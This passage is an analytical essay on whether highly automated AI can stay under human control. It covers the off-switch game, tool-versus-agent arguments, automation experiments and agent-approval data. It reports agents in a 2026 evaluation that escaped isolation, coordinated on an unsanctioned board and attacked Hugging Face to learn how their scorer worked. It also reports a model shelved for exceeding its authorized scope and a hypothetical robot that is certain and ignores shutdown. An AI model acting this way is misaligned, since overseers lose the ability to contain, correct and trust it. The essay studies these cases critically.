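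He uses this to answer the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who has argued that AI will not have destructive emotions such as self-preservation instincts unless people build them in. Nielsen's argument from evolution is close to LeCun's, and the same answer applies. An AI system could lack every drive that evolution produced and still work around obstacles, including people.

Western University's *We the Doomers* points out that an AI agent's goal has always come from outside the agent. Even today's agents, which take their goals in ordinary language, need someone to decide what to ask for. This supports Shneiderman's view that people are responsible. It doesn't settle whether people can control the agent, because Russell also assumes that people supply the objective, and he worries that they will leave something out. A company that asks for a lower heating bill gives the agent a reason to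 avoid the caretaker without asking it to.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects instead that a program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal would have to understand that it was causing problems for the people who set the goal. Russell replies that a machine can understand a harm without having an objective that counts against it. A self-driving car will go to any address, he says, and becoming a better driver won't by itself make it start refusing addresses divisible by 17.

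Russell also gives a present-day example. He argues that algorithms that choose social media content to maximize clicks learn to change users so that their clicks are more predictable. If he is right, millions of people have used an interface that lets them click on whatever they like while the software shaped what they liked. But he supports the example with a magazine article he co-wrote, and he says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization, so it illustrates his argument more than it proves it.

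The weak point in Russell's argument is its assumption of a fixed objective. A chess program has one because its programmers wrote down what counts as a win. A language model instead learns from large amounts of text and from further training that rewards some answers over others. Its behavior may be goal-directed in one task and much less so in the next. Testing is therefore needed to find out how far the objection applies to a particular system, and a designer can't answer the objection by pointing out that machines have no intentions.

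The same article is also relevant to Shneiderman's use of "safe", which he connects with an organization's culture of safety. The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued that such a culture would take care of serious risks from AI. Russell answers that a culture of safety, when it works, consists of people pointing out how things could fail, and that "with AI, the standard model is the failure mode". Shneiderman could agree with Russell's description of a culture of safety. He asks managers to collect reports of near misses, and a report that an agent had avoided its overseer would be very useful.

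### Tools that only advise

Before Shneiderman drew his chart, people who worried about superintelligence had debated whether AI should be a tool. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a research group studying the dangers of advanced AI had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which was far better than he was at planning routes. It finds the route that best meets some measure, such as the shortest time, and displays it. If he dislikes the route, he can ignore it or ask for another. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the result. Karnofsky's tool AI calculates which action would do best on a given measure and presents it to a person, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. If the measure is poorly chosen, the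 advice will be bad, but the person can refuse it.

Karnofsky's tool is narrower than Shneiderman's supertool. On Sheridan and Verplank's list, it stops at level 4, where the computer proposes one option and the person acts. A supertool can go further, as a phone camera does when it sets the focus and exposure by itself. But Karnofsky was thinking of a system with general intelligence, a much harder case than a camera, and he wanted a person to decide whether to carry out its plans.

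A person in that position is useful only if she can judge the plan. Anyone can see that a route to the airport goes through the wrong town, but a manager might approve a system's 400-step plan for reorganizing a hospital because the summary looked good. The system also writes the summary, and if it learned from managers' approvals, it may write summaries that get approved even when they don't inform the manager well. Karnofsky's distinction still helps, because a second expert or a different program can check a plan before it is executed.

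### The pressure to let tools act

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, accepted the distinction between tools and agents but doubted that tools would stay tools. The "want" in his title means that the people who build and buy tools have strong reasons to turn them into agents, not that software has desires.

Competition on cost and speed gives companies a reason to remove human approval. Suppose a program can draft a routine repair order in a minute, and an employee needs ten minutes to check it. The company completes six orders an hour for each checker if every order is checked, and 60 an hour if none are. A competitor that accepts a few bad orders can charge less. Where speed decides who wins, as in high-speed trading, a firm that waits for approval may have no business left. Each company therefore removes one more approval because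 its rivals have done so, even if none of them prefers agents on principle.

Branwen's other reason is that agents will be better at thinking. A system that can choose what to look at, which data to learn from, which experiment to run and how long to spend on a problem will learn more than one that passively receives data and returns an answer. For example, a search program that picks its next query after reading the first results will often find things that a single query would miss. If Branwen is right, a company can't get an agent's intelligence from a passive tool.

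Both arguments create difficulties for Shneiderman, who writes as if designers could choose any point on his chart, even though their employers have to sell the product. But the strength of the cost argument depends on how many orders a company checks and how long each check takes. A company can check only the orders above $1,000, and it can make checking faster with a better display, which is Shneiderman's usual remedy. If the display cut each check to two minutes, a checker could handle 30 orders an hour.

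Companies also compete under rules. Shneiderman proposes independent oversight by regulators, auditors and insurers, partly to stop companies from gaining an advantage by being careless. An insurer that charges more for unchecked orders gives every firm the same reason to check them. This reply works best where errors show up quickly and someone has to pay for them. It works less well where the harm is rare and very large, because a careless firm may stay ahead for years before anything happens.

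Russell wants developers to change what agents work towards, not to stop building them. In *Human Compatible* he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what these are and learn about them from how people behave. He argues, with a small piece of mathematics, that such a machine has a reason to let people stop it.

### The off-switch game

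*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that can carry out an act, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, a person either allows the act or switches the robot off. The robot's payoff is the act's value to the person. The person knows that value, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

Suppose the robot calculates a 0.6 probability that the act is worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −20. Being switched off is worth 0. The expected values are as follows.

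| What the robot does | If the act is good (0.6) | If the act is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for a person who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Waits for a person who errs a fifth of the time | +8 | −4 | 3.2 |

In the last row, the person makes mistakes in both directions. When the act is good, she allows it four times in five, for an average gain of 8. When it is bad, she wrongly allows it one time in five, for an average loss of 4. The expected value of waiting for her is therefore 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 4 = 3.2. A robot that picks the highest expected value will wait for her, even though she is sometimes wrong.

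Waiting helps the robot because the person's decision carries information that the robot lacks. If the robot had to decide alone, its best choice would be to switch itself off, which is worth zero. If the person never errs, the value of waiting is the average of the act's possible values, with every negative value replaced by zero. This is never less than the expected value of acting or switching off. In Russell's summary, an uncertain robot has a "non-negative incentive" to allow people to switch it off.

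A non-negative incentive can be zero, and a robot that is certain may have no incentive to wait for a person's decision. If the robot gives a probability of 1 to the act being worth +10, acting yields 10. Waiting for a person who errs a fifth of the time yields only 8, because she will sometimes block a good act. The robot then does better by ignoring her. The switch and the person are the same as before, and only a number in the robot's calculation has changed. The robot's "beliefs" in this game are just such numbers, so even someone who follows Shneiderman's rule about vocabulary can accept the result.

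With these payoffs and this person, acting beats waiting once the robot's probability that the act is good passes 16/18, or about 89 percent, which is short of certainty. A robot that wrongly put the probability at 95 percent would expect 8.5 from acting and 7.4 from waiting, so it would act. If the true probability were still 60 percent, the person would lose 2 on average, whereas waiting would have gained them 3.2.

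Horvitz's calendar program relied on the same kind of calculation, but a badly estimated probability wasted only a few seconds of the user's time. In the off-switch game, the estimate determines whether the person's switch has any effect.

If clearer displays cut the person's errors from a fifth of decisions to a twentieth, waiting at a probability of 0.6 would be worth 5.3 instead of 3.2, and the robot would act without her only above about 97 percent instead of 89. Shneiderman's previews and feedback would still help, then, both by improving the person's decisions and by giving a machine built on these lines more reason to defer. But a robot that is certain would not wait for someone who sometimes errs, even with a better display.

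The game assumes that the robot's payoff is whatever benefits the person. Guaranteeing this in a large trained system is the hardest part of the problem, and nobody yet knows how to do it. If the payoff were a lower heating bill, the robot's uncertainty about the caretaker's wishes would make no difference, because her wishes wouldn't affect the payoff.

Russell lists other open problems. A machine often affects several people who want different things. A medical system, for example, affects patients, relatives, doctors and insurers, and it is not obvious whose decision to switch it off should count. Preferences also change over time, and a machine rewarded for satisfying them might change them so that they are easier to satisfy. His proposal would then have the same fault he finds in social media.

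### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data sets, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI describes the events in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, published its own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026).

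The agents were taking part in an authorized cybersecurity evaluation and were supposed to be isolated. METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 joined the attack, which lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 20, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them.

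METR also examined what the agents' behavior was aimed at. The attack seemed to be primarily an effort to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. This is close to what Russell's argument predicts, because people set the agents a test and the agents pursued information about how it was marked, which nobody had asked for. The agents need not have had intentions for this to happen. METR's wording is cautious, though, and investigators working from messages may infer a more coherent purpose than the behavior had.

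Shneiderman could read the same events as an engineering failure of the kind he has warned about for decades. The isolation failed, hundreds of agents communicated on an unsanctioned channel, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own systems until days after the victim had made it public. A control center like those he recommends, with staff watching the traffic and able to stop the test, might have ended the attack on the first day. Records of the agents' activity let investigators reconstruct what happened, as a flight recorder does, and an outside body published its own account. It was also clear that OpenAI had to answer for the agents, as he says it should, without anyone having to decide whether the agents themselves were to blame.

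This reading explains most of what went wrong on OpenAI's side, and using the agents' goals to excuse the company would be the mistake he describes. But it doesn't explain why the isolation was needed. Someone operating 1,200 thermostats doesn't usually have to stop them from sending one another messages. The remedy also differs from those in Shneiderman's design principles, because it confines the machines and adds nothing to what a user can see or undo.

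His 2023 position on pausing fits this case poorly, because the attack happened during an evaluation and a halt to dissemination would not have prevented it. OpenAI responded by slowing development. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

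The second case has no victim, but it is closer to Shneiderman's subject because it concerns a product for the public. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model after internal safety tests in which it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

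A company can isolate a test system from the outside world, but isolation solves less here because a customer buys an agent to work on her files, accounts and programs. She would set its scope on the sort of control panel that Shneiderman recommends. If the agent sometimes exceeded that scope, the panel would show a limit that did not always hold, and she might give the agent more access than she would have without the panel.

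Failing to stay in scope doesn't by itself show that a model was pursuing a goal. A car can drift out of its lane because its sensors are poor. A model might misread a limit, lose track of it during a long task, or exceed it because doing so helps finish the job. Clearer instructions could fix a misreading, and repeated reminders might keep the model from losing track. When exceeding the limit helps with the task, a more capable model may do it more often, and the developer would probably have to change what the training rewards. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence of this last kind of failure because METR examined the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

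OpenAI caught the problem in testing and did not release the model, which is what Shneiderman asks of a reliable system's engineers. Branwen's argument implies there would have been more pressure to release it, although a single delayed release doesn't refute the argument, and competitors may not wait. Shneiderman's framework could accommodate the result with little change. Designers would count a limit set on the control panel as human control only after testing whether the model stays within it, including on tasks where breaking the limit would help the model succeed.

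## Whether automation and human control vary independently

A designer needs some way to tell how much control a product gives people before she can say that its control panel gives them any. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, a person's control falls each time the machine takes on more, but on Shneiderman's chart it does not have to. Which view is right depends largely on what counts as control.

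### Counting settings or counting results

Suppose a camera has ten settings and its user adjusts all of them by hand. An engineer then automates eight, so the user controls only the zoom and the timing of the shot.

| | All ten by hand | Eight automated |
|---|---|---|
| Settings she makes | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Pictures that come out as she intended | 60% | 90% |

She has lost four-fifths of her control if control means making the settings, but she has more than before if it means getting the picture she wanted.

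Measuring automation and control by counting camera settings guarantees a trade-off. If the camera chooses a share *a* of the settings, the photographer chooses 1 − *a*, so on any camera her control falls by exactly as much as automation rises. The share of good pictures has no such link to *a*. It rises if the camera focuses better than she does and falls if it focuses worse, and only a trial with photographers could show which happens.

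The number of settings also depends on how they are grouped. An engineer who treated aperture, shutter speed and light sensitivity as one setting, "exposure", would count eight settings on the same camera, of which the user makes two. The user's control would rise from 20 to 25 percent without any change to the camera. The count also gives color balance the same weight as the moment of the shot, though the moment matters far more to most photographers.

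Counting good pictures has a different fault, which is that a camera can score well by doing what most people want without giving its owner any control. Imagine one camera that always focuses on the nearest face and another that lets the owner touch the spot she wants in focus. If she wants a face sharp in 90 pictures out of 100 and a flower in the other 10, both cameras can get 90 percent right. If she photographs faces and flowers equally often, the first camera gets only 50 percent right, while the second still gets about 90. To measure her control, a researcher would have to vary what she wants and see whether the pictures change to match.

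Shneiderman uses "control" in several senses. He quotes Apple's design guidelines on giving users "complete, fine-grained control over their work", which suggests that the person makes the settings. He says ovens and dishwashers give people better control because people get what they want, which is a claim about results. He also says surgical robots allow finer control because surgeons can make more precise incisions in organs that are hard to reach. A product can do well in one sense and badly in another. For example, an oven with a single "roast chicken" button may produce a good dinner but leave the cook nothing to adjust.

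Tong describes the two axes as "independent", which is a stronger claim than Shneiderman needs. If they were statistically independent, a buyer couldn't predict how much control a product offers from how automated it is. In Shneiderman's own examples, automation affects control. Automatic focus gives the photographer more control over the picture, and an airbag gives the driver no control over when it opens. His argument requires only that automation can raise control in some products and lower it in others.

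### Partial measures of each axis

In the 2020 paper, Shneiderman called for "objective measures of the levels of control and autonomy" for different kinds of task. He expected them to lead to better guidelines, evaluations and theories. Researchers have worked on both axes, and the work on automation is older than the chart.

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues compared systems from earlier experiments by *degree of automation*. A system has a higher degree if the machine does more within one stage of a task, takes on a later stage (such as deciding instead of analyzing), or both. These rules rank many systems but not all. For example, one medical program might make the diagnosis by itself and leave the doctor to choose the treatment, while another might suggest a treatment after the doctor makes the diagnosis. The rules can't rank these two programs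 because the first does more within its stage and the second works at a later stage.

Several airlines started with fixed levels of cockpit automation and ran into the same difficulty. They concluded that the levels assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist", according to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration quoted by Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Pilots can separately switch on or off the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight director, which shows them how to steer. That gives eight combinations, and nobody can say whether the autopilot without the throttle is more automated than the throttle without the autopilot. The airlines let their pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation.

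On the control axis, the most developed idea is *meaningful human control*, which came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. As Liu and Xu describe it, people understand how a system makes its decisions and can intervene effectively, and investigators can trace responsibility for the outcome to a person. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions adapted from a theory of moral responsibility: the mechanism behind an action must respond to reasons for and against it, and somebody must take ownership of that mechanism. Liu and Xu acknowledge that the concept has no universally accepted definition and that people disagree about how to apply it.

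Even so, the three parts distinguish cases that a single axis would treat alike. An elevator passenger understands little about how the cars are coordinated, but she can change her mind about the floor. A doctor may understand a diagnostic program well and still lack control if the program overrides her correction, which Liu and Xu say would undermine the whole idea. None of the parts is measured numerically, though, so they don't help much in comparing two elevators.

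Liu and Xu report another definition that is closer to being measurable, in which people have control if they can make informed choices in time to affect what the system does. A researcher could test this by making a system fail repeatedly and counting how often the person notices and corrects the failure before it causes harm. Human-factors psychologists had been running roughly this kind of experiment for decades, though they usually called what they measured recovery from failure, not control.

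### The same product in different places

Without an agreed measure, admirers of the chart put the same product in different parts of it. Tong's January 2026 review gives a word processor with a spell-checker as an example of low automation and low control. Shneiderman had written that designers of spell-checking take care to "preserve user control" and avoid annoying interruptions, and he later listed spelling correction among his supertools.

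Shneiderman's placement of the spell-checker fits better if control is measured by who decides, since the writer chooses whether to change a word that the checker underlines. Tong doesn't explain his placement, but he may mean that the writer has little say over how the checker works. Some word processors also replace words as the writer types, and a writer who doesn't notice has lost some control over the text. Neither Tong nor Shneiderman offers a test that would settle the disagreement, which matters to designers because Tong's placement suggests that spell-checkers need more user control and Shneiderman's suggests that they have enough.

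Wei Xu, Liu's co-author, changes the chart in another way. In Xu (2026), *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, a handbook introduction, he describes two quadrants as failures, calling high automation with low control over-automation and high control with low automation over-control. Shneiderman had put airbags and pianos in those quadrants as appropriate designs, and marked the dangers in strips along the chart's edges. By Xu's definition, playing the piano would be over-control. Xu also counts elevators among the "active appliances", which he places where tasks are standardized, outside the region of high automation and high control. For Shneiderman, the elevator is one of the two everyday products that show the region exists.

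Xu also labels the horizontal axis "degree of AI autonomy" instead of automation. Shneiderman invited this by writing "automation/autonomy" throughout his paper, as if the words were interchangeable. The change makes the claim harder to defend. Suppose an engineer programs the camera to take a picture whenever it detects a smile. She has automated one more step, but that step was the user's decision to take a picture, and now nobody approves it. Autonomy in the sense of acting without approval removes one kind of control by definition. The user could still have other kinds, such as choosing when to turn the feature on and deleting unwanted pictures.

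A year earlier, in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025), Xu had warned that confusing automation with autonomy can lead people to underestimate the harm AI may do. In their joint chapter, Liu and Xu use "automation" only for fixed rules with predictable results and "autonomy" for AI that can do a task without human intervention in a given setting. They add that people must keep authority over such a system. This requirement is sound, but if a system must meet it to count as properly autonomous, the statement that more autonomy need not mean less control states a design goal without giving evidence that designers can achieve it.

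### What happens as a design matures

Shneiderman's placements also shift. Early in the 2020 paper he puts automatic transmissions and anti-lock brakes in the lower right, where automation is high and human control is low. Later he lists both among the "small automations" in examples meant to show that high automation and high control can go together.

Both placements make sense because they refer to different tasks. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply the pressure on each wheel automatically, faster than any driver could. The driver still decides when to brake and where to steer, and the car follows her better on a wet road than it would with locked wheels. She has little control over the brake pressure but a lot over the car. A product's position on the chart therefore depends on which task is meant. Shneiderman is usually most convincing when he picks the larger task, because users care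 about that one.

He also expects some products to move on the chart over time, as proven designs need less human supervision and safer cars eventually need less control from the driver. If every successful design went this way, high automation with high control would be a stage on the way to high automation with low control, and the old trade-off would return over a few decades.

The elevator doesn't fit that pattern neatly. Shneiderman mentions that the automated design replaced a human operator, who therefore lost control. Passengers now press a button instead of telling the operator where to go, and they decide as much as before. Whether human control of elevators fell depends on whose control is meant. Automatic transmissions are a simpler case. The driver gives up choosing the gear, which most drivers were glad to do, but still controls the car's speed.

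Self-driving cars are harder to fit into Shneiderman's framework because he places the cars of 2040 at high human control while moving much of that control to regional centers. If each supervisor in such a center watched 200 cars, she could give each car an average of 18 seconds an hour. She might set good speed limits for a storm, but she couldn't steer one car around a child. Adding her control to the driver's would make total human control look high even though neither of them could act in time to avoid the child.

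Needing less control is also different from having less. A driver may still have a steering wheel and a brake pedal after years of hardly using them, but *Ironies of Automation* explained why such a driver may be unable to use them well in an emergency. The driver may also not be watching the road. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers who turned to other tasks knew less about the traffic around them than drivers of manual cars did. This was true of both adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and highly automated driving. The review still considered the two very different, because someone using adaptive cruise control has to keep watching the road, while someone in a highly automated car can stop watching it.

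The trade-off can return in this way without any change to the controls. A car with the same pedals and override gives less control to a driver who has learned that she rarely needs them. Shneiderman's chart records only what the designer built, so it leaves out the effect of the driver's habits.

### What the experiments found

Psychologists who measure how people recover from automation failures expect a pattern they call the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. If a surgeon's navigation system does more of the work, the surgeon should operate faster and with less effort while the system is right, but the consequences should be worse when it makes a mistake.

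The 2014 meta-analysis tested this on 18 experiments, each of which compared two or more degrees of automation on the same task. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated, and again by how well people performed with them, counting only statistically significant differences. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between the two rankings. It is near +1 if performance improves at every step towards more automation, near −1 if it worsens at every step, and 0 if there is no overall relation.

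| What the researchers compared with the degree of automation | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it themselves | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in normal operation is the clearest of these results. The loss after a breakdown is smaller and appeared in five of the nine experiments. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and improved in two, and the average result was only just statistically significant. Because the researchers used rankings, the figures don't show how much worse people did.

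The losses were greatest when automation went from informing people to choosing for them. In six experiments that made this change, tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is more a lead for further research than a finding. It does agree with common sense, because a pilot who has watched the machine choose must quickly work out what it last did and why, which she would already know if she had been choosing the actions herself. The researchers advised that operators should keep some part in deciding and acting where a breakdown would be serious.

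They also warned against a simple rule that medium automation is best, because each increase in automation seemed to bring both a benefit and a cost. This counts against Shneiderman's claim if better design can't remove the cost. But the experiments were designed to vary how much of the task the machine did, not how much control the person had. The researchers looked at whether clear displays reduced the losses and found no sign that they did, but were reluctant to conclude that displays don't help because so few experiments addressed the question.

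Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the participants in the meta-analysis were mostly students. By their count, only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and those four gave little support to the lumberjack effect. One, with airline pilots, found that performance improved with automation in normal operation, but the other three found no such benefit. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no relation with automation. So the meta-analysis gave very little evidence for or against the effect in experts.

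In a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning presented what they called "four studies on the road to disillusionment". *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports their main test, in which licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear plant's control room, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. The lumberjack model predicted that crews with more support would have less situation awareness and handle failures worse. Instead, situation awareness rose with automation, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on performance when something failed. They concluded that the model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

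Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues, a group that included three researchers from the meta-analysis, disputed this in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They pointed out that a valve in the simulated plant failed while the computer support kept working. One would expect working support for procedures to help a crew deal with a stuck valve. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support itself stops or gives bad advice. This objection is hard to answer, and it means that the experiment did not test the prediction it set out to test.

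Their other objections are weaker, but together they matter. The experiment measured awareness by asking operators how important different readings were in a given plant state. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and it did not measure performance in normal operation. The crews also rated how far they felt out of the loop, and these ratings did follow the lumberjack pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning gave the ratings little weight because they had found no matching effect on performance.

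Wickens and colleagues called it an open question whether the lumberjack effect holds in real workplaces. Endsley (2024) was firmer, and judged the case against the effect unsupported because of faults in the study's methods and concepts.

Other experiments in demanding settings don't settle it either. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based versions of emergency procedures for a nuclear plant. With the most automated version, operators performed well and had less mental workload, but their situation awareness was lower, whereas Jamieson and Skraaning found the opposite in a similar task. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that workload in a complex control environment fell as automation rose, in both normal and disrupted periods. Performance varied least from person to person at the highest level, although Balfe et al. thought a middle level could bring much of the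 benefit more cheaply.

### Necessary, rare or removable

Shneiderman's defenders could claim that the trade-off between automation and human control isn't necessary, that it is rare, or that good design can remove it. The evidence for these claims differs a good deal.

The weakest claim, that more automation does not have to mean less control, needs only one example to establish it. The camera is such an example if control means getting the result one wants. Someone who measures control by the number of settings a person adjusts can reject the example, but that makes the trade-off true by definition, and it then gives designers no reason to avoid automation. Even some critics of automation would accept the claim. Bainbridge recommended simulator practice and machines that fail obviously, neither of which requires less automation.

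Nobody has shown that the trade-off is rare. Shneiderman's examples are successful products, such as elevators and cameras, so they can't show how often designers fail, and he grants that "many real-world designs are flawed". In laboratory experiments the trade-off is fairly common, at least for tasks that students can learn in a few hours. Studies of experts at work conflict, and the best-known one did not include an automation failure.

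The claim that design can remove the trade-off is the most important for Shneiderman and the hardest to judge. Slides on a NASA training site say that the greater problems of highly automated systems "can be mitigated by transparency", because it helps people stay aware, but mitigating a problem is less than removing it. What a better display can achieve also depends on the task. A photographer looks at every picture and can take another, so a preview and a touch of the screen may remove the trade-off entirely. A driver who has had nothing to do for an hour may be looking at her phone when the car makes a rare mistake, and a clear display won't help if she isn't watching it.

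An experiment could test the claim directly by varying automation and controls separately. One group would use a lightly automated system and another a highly automated one. Half of each group would have plain controls, and the other half would have the previews, feedback and overrides that Shneiderman recommends. The researchers would then make the automation fail and count how often people noticed and still got the result they wanted. The numbers below are invented to show what to look for.

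| Failures that people correct | Light automation | Heavy automation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain controls | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Better controls, if design removes the trade-off | 85% | 85% | 0 points |
| Better controls, if they only help everyone equally | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

The better controls in the last row are worth having because people correct more failures at both levels of automation, but the trade-off is as large as before. A company that tested only its highly automated product would see the share of failures corrected rise from 50 to 60 percent and might conclude that Shneiderman was right. To find out that he was wrong, it would also have to test a lightly automated version, which it may not want to build.

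## Whether people can control AI agents that do long tasks

An AI agent doing a long task may work for most of an hour, or change thousands of lines of code, before its user looks at anything. Even if the agent does only what she tells it to do, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, she may be unable to direct it because it works faster than she can read or because she can't judge what it has done. Or she may be able to direct it without improving the result.

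### Whether the person improves the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, an MIT study by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), combined 370 comparisons from more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap was −0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how widely the scores spread. On a test where scores typically vary by 10 points, that is about 2.3 points. Pairs gained where the person was stronger than the AI, and lost where the AI was stronger. They also did worse in tasks that called for a decision than in tasks that involved creating something.

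Most of those experiments used older AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI and includes 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026).

| Average *g* | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

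The margins of error overlap, so the second row doesn't show that the shortfall has grown. That row also uses only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage.

A person working with a program can do better than the person alone but worse than the program alone. Suppose a program reads 100 X-rays for fractures and gets 90 right, while a doctor alone gets 70 right. When the doctor works with the program and has the final say, she corrects 5 of its 10 mistakes but overrules it in 12 cases where it was right. Together they get 83 right.

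Shneiderman claims that combining high automation with high human control will greatly increase what people can do. The first row supports him, because people did better with AI than without it. The second row is harder to reconcile with his claim, because it suggests that letting a person overrule the machine often lowers the score. But the score may not reflect how serious each mistake is. If the doctor's 5 corrections were all missed fractures, and her 12 errors only sent patients for a second X-ray, the hospital would be right to keep her involved. The experiments also didn't measure how much control people had.

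Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This agrees with Shneiderman's idea of shared control, but the researchers call the analysis exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

### Who decides what

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user.

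| Level | The user is | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An operator | Directs every action |
| 2 | A collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can edit its work or take over at any point |
| 3 | A consultant | Supplies expertise and preferences when the agent, which leads, asks for them |
| 4 | An approver | Approves risky steps, and may set beforehand which steps those are |
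| 5 | An observer | Reads the activity logs and can press an emergency off switch |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts these levels and traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten. As on the older scale, each step up leaves the user less to do. But Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from capability, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes as how well an agent performs on benchmarks. A company can therefore run a very capable agent at level 1. That is part of what Shneiderman wants, although the agent would save its user little work.

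At level 4, Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless approvals". Some evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic published data on their habits in February 2026, which CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reposts. In three months, the agent's longest stretches of work without a stop grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. According to Blockchain News, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

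Experienced users may have kept control in another form, by watching and stepping in instead of checking every step. The figures can't confirm this, because new users can refuse an action when asked and so have less need to interrupt, while users who have switched off approval requests can only interrupt.

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93 percent of the requests they see. Users could have excellent control or none at that approval rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of which would do damage, and the user refuses 70. Her refusals could include all 20 if she reads the requests carefully, but would include only one or two on average if she refuses at random. A researcher would have to know which requests were harmful to tell these cases apart.

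Anthropic's later study *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers decisions instead of clicks, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished. The agent made about 80 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each user message set off about 10 actions.

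The study also suggests that directing an agent well improves results. Sessions with users who seemed to be novices at the task ended in verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. Knowing the subject mattered more than knowing how to program. An accountant who could state exactly which rules a script had to enforce counted as an expert even if she had never used the programming language.

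Experts also got more work out of each message, about 12 actions compared with 5 for novices. So the people who delegated the most per instruction also succeeded the most, as Shneiderman would predict. The evidence is limited because Anthropic sells the product, an AI model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, and nobody checked whether the code was useful afterwards. The study also left out sessions that run without a person taking part, where control is most in doubt.

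### Half a million lines in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised AI agents that translated a whole program into another programming language. The program, Bun, is a popular tool for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version by hand in Zig over a year. In May 2026 he had the agents translate it into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had plagued it. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was writing about his employer's product.

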